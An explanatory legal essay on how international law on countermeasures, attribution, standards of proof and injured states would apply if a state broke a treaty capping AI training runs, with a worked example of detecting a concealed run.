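# International law on countermeasures and self-help against violators of an AI agreement

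## What does international law let a state do when another state breaks an agreement?

In international law, self-help means that a state enforces its own rights against another state, without a court or police force. Much of this is ordinary diplomacy. Countermeasures are more controversial. They are non-forcible acts that would normally be unlawful, but that the law excuses because they aim to make a wrongdoing state comply. Governments have long taken countermeasures in disputes over matters such as trade and air routes. A newer question is whether self-help could extend to sabotaging an AI project after a state has broken an agreement to limit AI development.

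No binding international agreement limits AI training today. The nearest instruments are the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and the European Union's AI Act. The Convention, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used, but sets no limit on training. The AI Act imposes extra duties for very large models but does not forbid them.

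*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyber operations or, if necessary, attacks on data centres. By contrast, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, lists sabotage as one of its "Protective Actions". The difference matters legally because a countermeasure must respond to a breach, and without a treaty, a state that trains an enormous model has usually broken no promise.

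Enforcement falls to individual states because they cannot rely on the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to provide it. The Court hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a case usually takes years, while training a large model takes months. The Court also cannot force states to obey its rulings. In 1986 it held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed the Security Council resolution that called for compliance.

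### A running example

Suppose that several states, including A, B and C, conclude a treaty that caps every AI training run at 10^24 FLOP. A private company in State B exceeds the cap. State A learns of this from its own intelligence services and considers a cyber operation to halt or spoil the run. B made the same promise to State C, while State D never joined the treaty. The treaty has no enforcement clause, so general international law determines what A may do.

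A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer's computers process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the computers to run them has the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through the run, which lets the developer resume after a fault. If a run is interrupted, the developer may therefore lose a few hours' work or the whole project, depending on whether its checkpoints survive.

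FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on numbers with a decimal point. The treaty's cap applies to the total number of operations in a run, not the computer's speed. A good data-centre chip from 2023 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, so one chip would need about 79 years to reach the cap of 10^24, and a thousand chips would need about a month. The cap is low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly twenty times as many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

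### The available responses

If state B breaks an agreement with state A, A's safest response is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. A can expel B's diplomats, or stop the sale of advanced chips to B's companies if no trade agreement requires A to allow it. A needs no legal justification and, strictly, no proof of a breach, because such acts are lawful even if B has done nothing wrong. The weakness of retorsion is that B may be willing to put up with it.

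A may also be able to suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 60 covers a "material" breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, as a cap on training surely would be. The other parties can then suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend it in its own relations with the violator, and any innocent party can suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes everyone's position. This is an odd remedy for an AI treaty because it frees A to train above the cap too, which is the race the parties wanted to avoid. Suspension also gives A no right to interfere with B's computers, since the rules that protect them come from general international law and not from the AI treaty.

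A countermeasure is an act by A that would normally breach an obligation to B, but that the law excuses because B broke the law first and A is trying to bring it back into compliance. For example, A might freeze the assets of B's government or withhold benefits it promised B in another treaty. The countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the breach. NATO members broadly accept that a state may answer a cyber wrong by non-cyber means and vice versa, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press report on a survey of their published positions. On that view, A could in principle answer a forbidden training run with a cyber operation. South Korea's position, as summarised in CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025), is that countermeasures may be necessary to protect the victim because the anonymity of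 cyberspace often leaves it at a structural disadvantage. A countermeasure may not involve force. The right to take one belongs to an injured state, meaning a state entitled to invoke the breach as a wrong done to itself, and strict conditions govern how it acts.

The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The plea does not depend on any earlier breach, so State A might raise it even against State D, which never promised to respect the cap, if D's AI project were dangerous enough.

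Self-defence is the only response that lets a state decide on its own to use force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs", and most states hold that an armed attack is graver than a mere use of force. To invoke self-defence over a breach of an AI agreement, a state would have to show that a company's running computers in a warehouse amounted to an armed attack.

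Finally, A can take the matter to the UN Security Council. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, whether or not B has broken any agreement. Such a decision requires nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member can veto coercive measures against itself. Two of the five, the United States and China, are home to the leading AI developers, so the Council is least likely to act in the cases that would worry the other parties most.

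### The Articles on State Responsibility

The Articles on State Responsibility contain the standard wording on countermeasures and the plea of necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted them in August 2001 after about four decades of intermittent work. The 59 articles (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001) set out when a state is responsible for a breach, what it must do afterwards and how other states may react. The International Law Commission (2007) printed them in its yearbook with an official commentary on each, which lawyers also routinely cite.

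The Articles draw their authority from customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. They are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly, which took note of them in December 2001, has repeatedly put off deciding whether to turn them into one. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), write that the Articles largely reflect the custom on state responsibility. The chapter also records dissent about the custom's reach from Russia and Iran, which argued in UN talks on cyber security between 2021 and 2025 that only a new treaty could hold states accountable for unlawful cyber conduct.

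Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct, whether an act or an omission, is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The definition does not include damage or bad intent. Governments apply the same test to cyber conduct. Austria's 2024 position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Cyber espionage against government departments*, repeats the test almost word for word.

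In the running example, the second element, breach, looks easy to establish, at least if the treaty obliges B to keep its companies under the cap. B could not excuse the run by showing that its domestic law permitted it, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful. The first element, attribution, is harder to establish because the company is private. The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as a state's own, and they do not make a government answerable for everything that happens on its territory. Under Article 13 a state can breach only an obligation that binds it at the time, so State D, which the treaty does not bind, may train at any scale without violating it.

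The same two elements apply to A. If its intelligence service sabotages the run, the conduct is A's own, and if the operation breaches an obligation A owes to B, it is a second wrongful act unless A has an excuse. Articles 20 to 25 list six excuses: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, *force majeure* (an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes performance impossible), distress (an official's need to save lives in their care) and necessity. *Force majeure* and distress do not apply to deliberate sabotage of this kind. Consent might, if B agreed to such measures when it signed. None of the six excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states cannot depart even by treaty. Even with a valid excuse, Article 27 requires A to resume performing its obligation once the excuse lapses, and A may still have to compensate B for material loss.

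### How the rules apply to cyber operations

The Articles contain no rules specific to cyber operations, so government lawyers often start with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) on these. Nineteen experts in international law wrote it under the direction of Michael Schmitt, in a project led by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn. The first edition, published in 2013, covered the most serious cyber operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place in war. The second added the more common incidents below that level. Much of the argument about AI sabotage concerns incidents of this kind.

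The *Manual* is not binding. States make international law, by treaty and by custom, and the *Manual* only describes what a group of scholars think that law is. The CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page attributes the book's views to its authors alone, not to NATO, the centre or any state. The experts also disagreed on some points. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). All the experts accepted that, in the law of armed conflict, a cyber operation is an "attack" if someone can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage physical objects. Only a minority would have said the same of an operation that merely disables a system, and states have since taken differing views. This wartime concept is separate from the "armed attack" that triggers self-defence. However, the experts' disagreement would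 extend to an operation that ruined a training run but left the machines intact.

A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is in preparation. The CCDCOE launched the five-year revision in 2021 to take account of what states have done and said since 2017. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably for the new edition. The plan was to publish in 2027, but that date may change. Liivoja still used the 2017 text in September 2026.

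Government statements carry more weight than the *Manual* because they are evidence of what states take the law to be. In October 2026, 37 states had a published position on international law in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. Gronke and Steinbrecher's lists give the same total: 23 states had a position when the UN talks began in December 2021, another 12 published one during the talks, and Belgium and Slovenia followed. The 37 include China, Russia and the United States, but not India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

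The number of states that have taken a position is much higher if collective statements are counted. The African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members in 2024, and the European Union issued a declaration in November of that year. During the talks, the EU said that more than a hundred states had spoken individually or collectively. In a survey reported by ComplexDiscovery, Agnes Kasper of the CCDCOE and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher there, found that 17 of NATO's 32 members had their own national position by early 2026. Ten more had joined only the EU declaration, and Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. Every allied position affirms that existing international law applies to cyber operations, and none calls for a new treaty.

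The legal weight of these documents is unsettled. Kubo Mačák of the University of Exeter, whose study is reported in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*, argues that they contain legal reasoning and so are more than policy, but that governments should state what legal effect they intend. He also found that most of the 37 states are in the global north. An agreement on AI would need parties well beyond that group, and states disagreed much more in the wider UN talks than in the NATO survey. Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution about applying self-defence to cyber operations at all. Israel, Switzerland and Senegal, among others, wanted further work on countermeasures. Gronke and Steinbrecher say China took the opposite view, that such discussions might be premature while attribution and state responsibility remained unresolved.

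## When is a forbidden training run the state's own breach, and how strong must the proof be?

A state that suspects a forbidden training run must determine whether the run took place, whether the other state is legally responsible for it, and how certain it must be before it responds. State A could have a perfect record of the company's computations and still have no claim against State B if State B is not legally responsible for the run. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes legal attribution from technical attribution, which traces conduct to particular machines and people. A government's public accusation is political attribution and cannot by itself justify a countermeasure.

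The cap applies to a run's total operations, so if a thousand chips need a month to reach it and A discovers the run after a week, B may not have breached anything yet. In its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice distinguished a wrongful act from the preparations for it. A treaty can address this by adding a duty that applies earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require each party to report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts. The same thousand chips would pass that threshold in about seven hours, so a secret run of any importance would put B in breach almost at once.

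### Whose conduct is the run?

The simplest case is a state laboratory. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whether the organ is a ministry, an army unit or a research institute. B is still responsible for a laboratory that its domestic law calls independent if the laboratory in fact depends completely on the government. Under Article 7, B is also responsible if scientists at a defence laboratory exceed the cap against the minister's instructions. The exception is when they act in a purely private capacity, for instance by using the laboratory's chips for their own start-up.

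Article 5 covers companies that exercise public powers under domestic law, but only when they are using those powers. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with its own police, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. Most commercial AI training resembles the ticket sales, even if the developer also has government contracts. Training might be B's act if B's law put the firm in charge of national cyber defence and the firm trained the model for that task. Rule 15 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* combines Articles 4 and 5. Rule 16 covers organs that one state lends to another, so if State C placed its national laboratory under B's exclusive orders, the laboratory's training run would be B's conduct.

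If an ordinary private company trained the model, A would rely on Article 8, which Rule 17 of the *Manual* follows. Article 8 attributes conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it, and any one of these is enough. A request from B's ministry to train the model would count as an instruction even if it left the details to the company. But if the ministry ordered a model below the cap and the company kept training past the cap, B could argue that the company had exceeded its instructions. That argument would fail if B controlled the training run.

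State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's either. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute a seizure of property by Iran's state oil company to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to the state where the government had used its ownership to obtain a particular result.

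Finally, under Article 11 a state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of Iran. Adoption requires more than approval. The training run would not become B's act just because B's president praised the company's new model, but it probably would if B took over the project and presented it as a national programme. Chen and colleagues also report a suggestion that a state may adopt a private operation by using its cyber capabilities to shield that operation. On that view, B might become responsible by defending the data centre against A, although this alone would be weak evidence because governments routinely protect companies from foreign intrusion.

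### How much control is enough?

Most disputes under Article 8 concern control, and international courts have used two tests for it. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for funding, training and arming the contra rebels, but not for everything the rebels did. To attribute the rebels' violations to the United States, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they occurred.

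The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). Its appeal judges required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state not only financed and equipped the group but also helped plan and supervise its military operations. However, they were trying an individual and had to decide whether the conflict was international, not whether a state was responsible for a breach. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility. It did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, despite Serbia's extensive support for the Bosnian Serb army, and held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide.

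Effective control remains the majority view, and Chen and colleagues cite Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway as supporters. Under this test, the state must control the specific operation from start to finish, including having the power to make it fail. Supporters of overall control argue that it suits cyber operations better, because governments can keep their links with hackers informal and deniable. Chen and colleagues think state practice could eventually produce such a rule, but they consider it premature to say that one already exists.

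Suppose B gives the company cheap electricity, subsidised chips and a promise to buy the finished model. Funding, tools, encouragement and toleration do not together amount to effective control. If officials also sat on the committee that planned the company's training programme, A could argue that B had overall control of the company, though judges designed that test for armed groups. Under the majority view, A would still need evidence that the officials controlled this run, which would probably be in B's own files.

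### A duty to stop private runs

Treaty drafters can avoid most of this argument by making a government's failure to stop a forbidden run a breach in itself. In Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises to conduct no training run above the cap and also "not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A would then not need to show that the company acted for B, because the failure would lie with B's regulators and police, who are state organs under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

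Courts have often reasoned this way. In the Tehran case, Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy before it adopted the occupation. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), which concerned the Myanmar army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya minority, the International Court of Justice held Myanmar responsible both for genocide by its own forces and for breaking a separate duty to prevent genocide. Myanmar had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks, according to the guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

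Without such a clause, A has little else to rely on. Rule 6 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes a general duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for cyber operations that seriously harm other states' rights. A company training a model on its own computers is not normally conducting such an operation.

The clause may create a duty of result or a duty of due diligence. Under a duty of result, B is in breach whenever a forbidden run takes place in its jurisdiction, however hard it tried to stop it. If the duty is one of due diligence, B is in breach only if it failed to take reasonable measures against a run it knew or should have known about. In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court read the duty to prevent genocide as one of due diligence, so Serbia had to use all means reasonably available to it but did not have to succeed. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes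 Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea similarly interpreted a duty to "ensure" compliance by private contractors.

These precedents make the draft's wording less strict than it looks. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence. Article IV uses "not to permit", and under Article V each party "ensures" that large groups of AI chips are in declared facilities. B could argue that it never permitted a run that the company concealed from it, and that even "prevents" and "ensures" require only reasonable efforts. If the parties want a duty of result, they should write that a run above the cap is a breach by the state where it takes place, regardless of fault. That would also expose a conscientious government to countermeasures because of one dishonest company, so some states might refuse to sign.

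The choice affects what A must prove. Evidence of the run and its location is enough for a duty of result, but for due diligence A must also show what B knew and what it could have done. The draft makes this easier by requiring a party that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it. Once A has handed over convincing evidence, B can hardly plead ignorance if the run continues. The distinction between the two duties is not absolute. The International Law Commission cites *Colozza v. Italy*, in which the European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as a duty of result but still examined what more Italy could have done.

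Neither kind of duty deals with a run split across several states. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that developers could spread a run across companies or countries, which makes it harder to count and attribute. If companies in B, C and D each contributed 4 × 10^23 operations to the same model, the total would exceed the cap even though no country hosted more than 40 per cent of the cap. The treaty would need a rule for adding up the parts and deciding which parties had failed to stop them.

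### What standard of proof applies?

The Articles on State Responsibility do not cover evidence. In court, the accusing state bears the burden of proof. Even if the accused state produces no evidence, the judges still examine whether the accuser's evidence is good enough, according to a Just Security article on the Myanmar case. B's silence would therefore not prove A's claim. Some scholars would shift the burden to the state whose computers were involved, since it has better access to the facts, but Chen and colleagues do not regard this as existing law. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, over mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, helps A somewhat. The International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the territory, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

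No single standard of proof applies to every claim. From lowest to highest, the standards are prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it; a preponderance of evidence, which means more likely than not; clear and convincing evidence; and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, an entry in its online guide to cyber law, describes the standard for countermeasures as unsettled but finds that tribunals tend to require clear and convincing evidence. Under that standard, the accuser must show that its claims are substantially more likely than not to be true.

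The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof for the gravest accusations. In *Bosnian Genocide* it demanded "fully conclusive" evidence. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) says this standard makes findings of genocide rare by design. ABC News' *Myanmar is the first state found responsible for genocide* (2026) reported that Myanmar was the first state the Court found to have committed genocide. Nine judges were persuaded, while six thought the evidence allowed other reasonable explanations of the army's intent. A breach of an AI cap involves no comparable question of intent, so A would probably not have to meet this standard. A closer model is the standard the Court applied in 2007 to the allegation that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, which was a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

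Governments usually take countermeasures without a judge, and lawyers dispute whether any legal standard of proof applies at that stage. The European lawyers in Chen and colleagues' group think that international law sets none and that the responding state bears the risk of error. Their Chinese colleagues think that some threshold applies but are unsure whether anyone can define it. National positions are also vague. Germany refers to a sufficient level of confidence and Estonia to reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution is no reason to lower the standard of proof. The prevailing view is that a more severe response requires stronger proof, so sabotaging a major AI project would require much better evidence than briefly suspending payments.

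In 2020 the US Defense Department's general counsel said that it is often unclear, in the time available, whether an act is wrongful and attributable to a state, and that countermeasures are unavailable in those cases. Norway, in a position also recorded by the CCDCOE, advises states that are in doubt to prefer retorsion, which is lawful even if the accusation is wrong.

### How much does one alarm prove?

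A hypothetical example shows why a good detector may still provide poor evidence. Suppose that A monitors 1,000 large data centres and that 5 per cent of them, or 50, are hosting a forbidden run. A's detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of forbidden runs, and also for 5 per cent of the data centres that are obeying the rules. It will correctly flag 45 violators and wrongly flag about 47 of the 950 innocent centres. If A knows only that a given data centre has set off the alarm, the chance that it is hosting a forbidden run is therefore

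0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%.

That would not meet even the preponderance standard. The figure depends heavily on how common violations are. With the same detector, it falls to about 15 per cent if only 1 in 100 data centres is in violation, and rises to about 82 per cent if 1 in 5 is.

A second signal can help a great deal, but only if it does not share the first signal's errors. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centres, including infrared images, electricity use, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. They consider none of these foolproof and recommend combining them. But infrared images and electricity data may both make a data centre busy with permitted work look like one training a forbidden model, while an employee's testimony would have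 different weaknesses.

Suppose that the second signal has the same error rates as the first. In the partly dependent case below, the second signal also gives a false alarm half the time when the first does, but it still detects 90 per cent of forbidden runs.

| Evidence | Chance of a forbidden run |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 49% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 94% |
| Two alarms with partly dependent errors | 63% |
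| Two alarms that always agree | 49% |
| One alarm, while an independent second detector stays silent | 9% |

An intelligence service that treated partly dependent signals as independent would thus report 94 per cent when the true figure was 63 per cent. The detector that did not go off also matters, because a service that looks only for confirmation may leave it out.

These percentages concern only whether the run happened. If the treaty imposes a duty of due diligence and A is 80 per cent sure that B neglected its duty, then the chance that B is in breach after two independent alarms is about 76 per cent (0.94 × 0.80). Under a duty of result, it stays at 94 per cent. No court has attached a number to "clear and convincing" evidence, but 94 per cent much more plausibly meets that standard than 76 per cent does.

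Real error rates would have to come from tests, and governments would still disagree about how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about the remaining uncertainty, not results from the science of telling explosions from earthquakes.

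### Does A have to show its evidence?

A has no general duty to publish its evidence. Chen and colleagues found that no state with a published position regards disclosure as a legal requirement, although Russia has urged governments not to blame a state publicly without technical evidence. According to the CCDCOE's *Attribution*, Australia, France, Germany and several others hold that a state need not even announce its conclusion. Norway argues that giving detailed grounds could reveal how a state detects intrusions and what it can do in return. The Chinese lawyers in Chen's group reply that secrecy makes mistaken accusations more likely. Secrecy also gives B no chance to correct an error before A acts. If the dispute reached a court, A would have to choose between revealing its sources and risking defeat.

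A's evidence may come from spying that broke international law. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. The Court condemned the sweep as a violation of Albania's sovereignty but still relied on the mines it found. The European lawyers would likewise let A use unlawfully obtained evidence, but would hold A responsible for how it obtained that evidence. Their Chinese colleagues think that good faith generally rules such evidence out, and that a response based on it would be unlawful. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by authorising particular methods of gathering evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes satellite, signals and cyber capabilities among the means of verification, as long as parties use them consistently with the agreement.

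### What happens if A is wrong?

A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. The International Law Commission applies an objective test, under which B must actually have committed a wrongful act. In 2016 the United States accepted this risk for mistakes about attribution as well as mistakes about whether a breach occurred. If the run was below the cap, or above it but B had met its duty of due diligence, A cannot justify its sabotage as a countermeasure.

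Good faith does not restore that excuse. In the 1978 *Air Service Agreement* arbitration between the United States and France, the tribunal remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others. The Commission rejects the view that this lets a state rely on its own belief, because the tribunal went on to find that the United States was responding to an actual breach. The rule is harsh on a careful government that was deceived, but without it an innocent state would bear the harm from another state's mistake. The rule also gives A a reason to keep investigating when its evidence is good but not conclusive.

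If A was mistaken, it must stop the operation and make full reparation under Articles 30 and 31. It must restore what it damaged, if possible, and compensate B for the remaining loss, including any lost profits B can establish. It may also owe B an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology. B might recover less if it had falsified its records, because reparation under Article 39 depends partly on B's own contribution to the damage.

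The sums could vary widely. A lawful run just below the cap would use about 690,000 chip-hours, worth some $2 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. But a false alarm might also come from a data centre that was running services for banks or hospitals rather than training a model, and the damage could then greatly exceed the cost of the computing. Until A made reparation, B would be the injured state and could take countermeasures of its own.

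## Which states may respond to the breach?

Even if State A can prove that the run took place and that State B is responsible for it, A may not be entitled to take countermeasures, because B made its promise to several states at once. Any state, including A, C and even D, may call on B to respect the treaty, because the International Law Commission requires no special entitlement to protest. But under Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility, only an injured state has a recognised right to take countermeasures.

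### Who counts as injured?

Under Article 42, A is plainly injured if B owed the obligation to A individually. This is true of every obligation in a treaty between A and B alone, and of some obligations in treaties with many parties. Most states have joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, but a government that fails to protect a foreign embassy wrongs the state whose embassy it is. An AI treaty could contain similar duties. If B agreed to admit A's inspectors to a data centre and then turned them away, it would wrong A individually. By contrast, B owes compliance with the cap on training to all the parties together.

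The breach of a collective obligation injures a state if it "specially affects" that state, setting it apart from the other parties. The Commission's example is pollution on the high seas that washes up on the beaches of one or two states. It is harder to say which states a training run specially affects. A might argue that it is B's main military rival and that the new model would shift the balance between them. Governments have reason to stretch this category. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others* (2024), cite a press report that the United States counted allies that had financed Ukraine among the states specially affected by Russia's invasion, but they do not say whether they find this convincing.

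Finally, a breach injures every other party if it radically changes the position of all of them with respect to further performance of the obligation. Lawyers call such obligations interdependent, because each party's performance depends on everyone else's. No party has to show damage. The Commission's examples are disarmament treaties, nuclear-free zones and the Antarctic Treaty. If one party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed a new piece of the continent, it would injure all the others, although none of them had lost anything measurable.

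### Is a cap on AI training like a disarmament treaty?

States give up weapons under a disarmament treaty because the other parties do the same, so one party's cheating removes the reason for everyone's restraint. A cap on AI training works the same way if the parties accepted it to end a race. State A promised not to train larger models in return for the same promise from B and C, and B's secret training run deprives A of what it bargained for.

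The comparison is weaker if the parties accepted the cap because they thought very large models were dangerous to whoever built them. A government that believed this would have reason to keep its own companies below the cap even after B cheated, just as one state's use of torture gives no other state a reason to torture. The Commission notes that lawyers have sometimes confused interdependent obligations with human rights and environmental duties, which states do not owe on an all-or-nothing basis.

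Most real agreements would probably rest on both motives. A also has another argument under the Commission's commentary, which counts a breach as radical if it affects all the other parties' enjoyment of their rights. If the treaty entitles each party to a world in which nobody trains such models, one large training run could destroy that right for everyone. However, the commentary goes further than the text of Article 42, which mentions only the further performance of the obligation.

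The size and kind of the breach matter too. The Commission wanted this category to be narrow, and it accepted that some breaches of an interdependent treaty do not undermine the other parties' performance. A deliberate run at a hundred times the cap very likely would undermine it. A run that exceeded the cap by 2 per cent because the developer had miscounted its operations probably would not, and neither would a report that arrived a week late. Concealment could change that, since the other parties may be unable to keep to their own limits if they cannot trust B's reports.

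If B's breach is serious enough, A, C and every other party may take countermeasures in their own right. Under Article 46, each injured state may act separately, so A does not need C's consent or a vote. A also cannot waive C's claim, so if A accepted compensation and dropped its own claim, B would still be responsible to C.

### Why suspending the cap could defeat the treaty

The Commission modelled Article 42 on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 60(2)(c), a party may suspend an interdependent treaty towards all the other parties, not only the violator. If A suspended the cap, it would also be free of its promise to C, which had done nothing wrong. C would then face two states that could train above the cap, and would have a stronger reason to suspend the cap too.

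The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, broke down in much this way. After Russia withdrew in 2023, the United States and several other parties suspended their obligations. They relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, a separate ground in the law of treaties, as Talita Dias notes in a 2024 research paper for Chatham House, a policy institute in London.

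Suspension is also slow. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency, and B's run could be over by then. The Commission recognises that suspension may be of little value to an injured state that mainly wants the breach ended and its effects repaired.

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force, and A can choose which of its obligations to stop performing. In 2023 the United States announced countermeasures against Russia for violating New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It withheld notifications and data that the treaty required, but said it would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. A could likewise keep to the cap while withholding some other benefit from B.

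### What if B owed the duty only to the group?

If a court decided that the cap was not interdependent, and B's run had not specially affected any state, there would be no injured state. A and C would then have to rely on Article 48. It applies where a state breaks an obligation that it owes to a group of states and that protects a collective interest of the group, as a limit on dangerous AI surely would. Any member of the group may demand that B stop, seek assurances that it will not repeat the breach, and claim reparation for those whom the obligation protects. A member may also sue if a court has jurisdiction. The Gambia could bring its genocide case against Myanmar on this basis, even though Myanmar's conduct had not specially affected it.

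The Articles leave open whether A and C could also take countermeasures. Under Article 54 they may take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose to avoid settling the point. Some scholars argue that the phrase includes countermeasures, because a valid countermeasure is lawful. The Commission found in 2001 that state practice was sparse and that no clear right existed. It listed six episodes since 1978 in which states had reacted, mostly with trade embargoes, asset freezes and flight bans, to a wrong that had not injured them individually.

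One of the six shows why such episodes are weak evidence of a legal right. In 1998 Britain wanted to ban Yugoslav flights because of repression in Kosovo, but its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. The government first planned to give notice, then imposed the ban at once. It said President Milošević had forfeited the notice period "on moral and political grounds", which is not a claim that the ban was a countermeasure.

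Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025) distinguishes two ideas that governments often confuse. In a third-party countermeasure, a state may act because the violator broke an obligation owed to it as well as to the injured state. In a collective countermeasure, a state acts at the injured state's request, even if the violator owed the acting state nothing.

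The International Court of Justice touched on the matter in *Nicaragua*, where the United States said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua's support for rebels. The Court held that Nicaragua's alleged acts could justify proportionate countermeasures by those three states, but "could not justify counter-measures taken by a third State". The ruling may not settle the question for all countermeasures, because the American measures included force, which no countermeasure may involve, and the three states had not asked for them. James Crawford, who guided the Commission's work to its conclusion, thought that a request might have changed the result. Chatham House also finds it unclear whether the Court meant to exclude non-forcible measures in every case.

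Governments remain divided. When the Commission proposed a right to third-party countermeasures in 2000, thirteen states opposed it, ten were cautious and only six spoke in favour, by Jackson and Paddeu's count. Opponents feared that powerful states would abuse the right, that it would bypass the Security Council, and that several states acting at once would together do disproportionate harm. In the cyber context, Delerue found that 11 of the 33 states with a published position in June 2025 had addressed the issue, six of which clearly supported some form of countermeasure by states that are not injured. Poland, one of the six, opposed the right in 2000. The table adds views states have expressed elsewhere, as reported by Chatham House and by Jackson and Paddeu.

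| View of countermeasures by states that are not injured | States |
|---|---|
| Lawful in at least some cases | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland, Italy, Poland |
| Unsettled, or worth considering | Algeria, Denmark, Netherlands, New Zealand, United Kingdom |
| Not lawful | Brazil, Canada, China, France, Iran, Russia |

Counting Russia as an opponent is debatable, since Jackson and Paddeu describe it as doubtful rather than opposed. The United States has never clearly endorsed the right, although it often imposes sanctions for wrongs done to others.

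Even the supporting states' statements may not help A much. Estonia's concerns help for an injured state. The other five states in Delerue's study accept third-party countermeasures. However, Poland and Ireland emphasise peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression, while Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica refer to obligations owed to the whole international community. B owes compliance with the cap only to the other treaty parties, and none of the five statements clearly covers that kind of duty.

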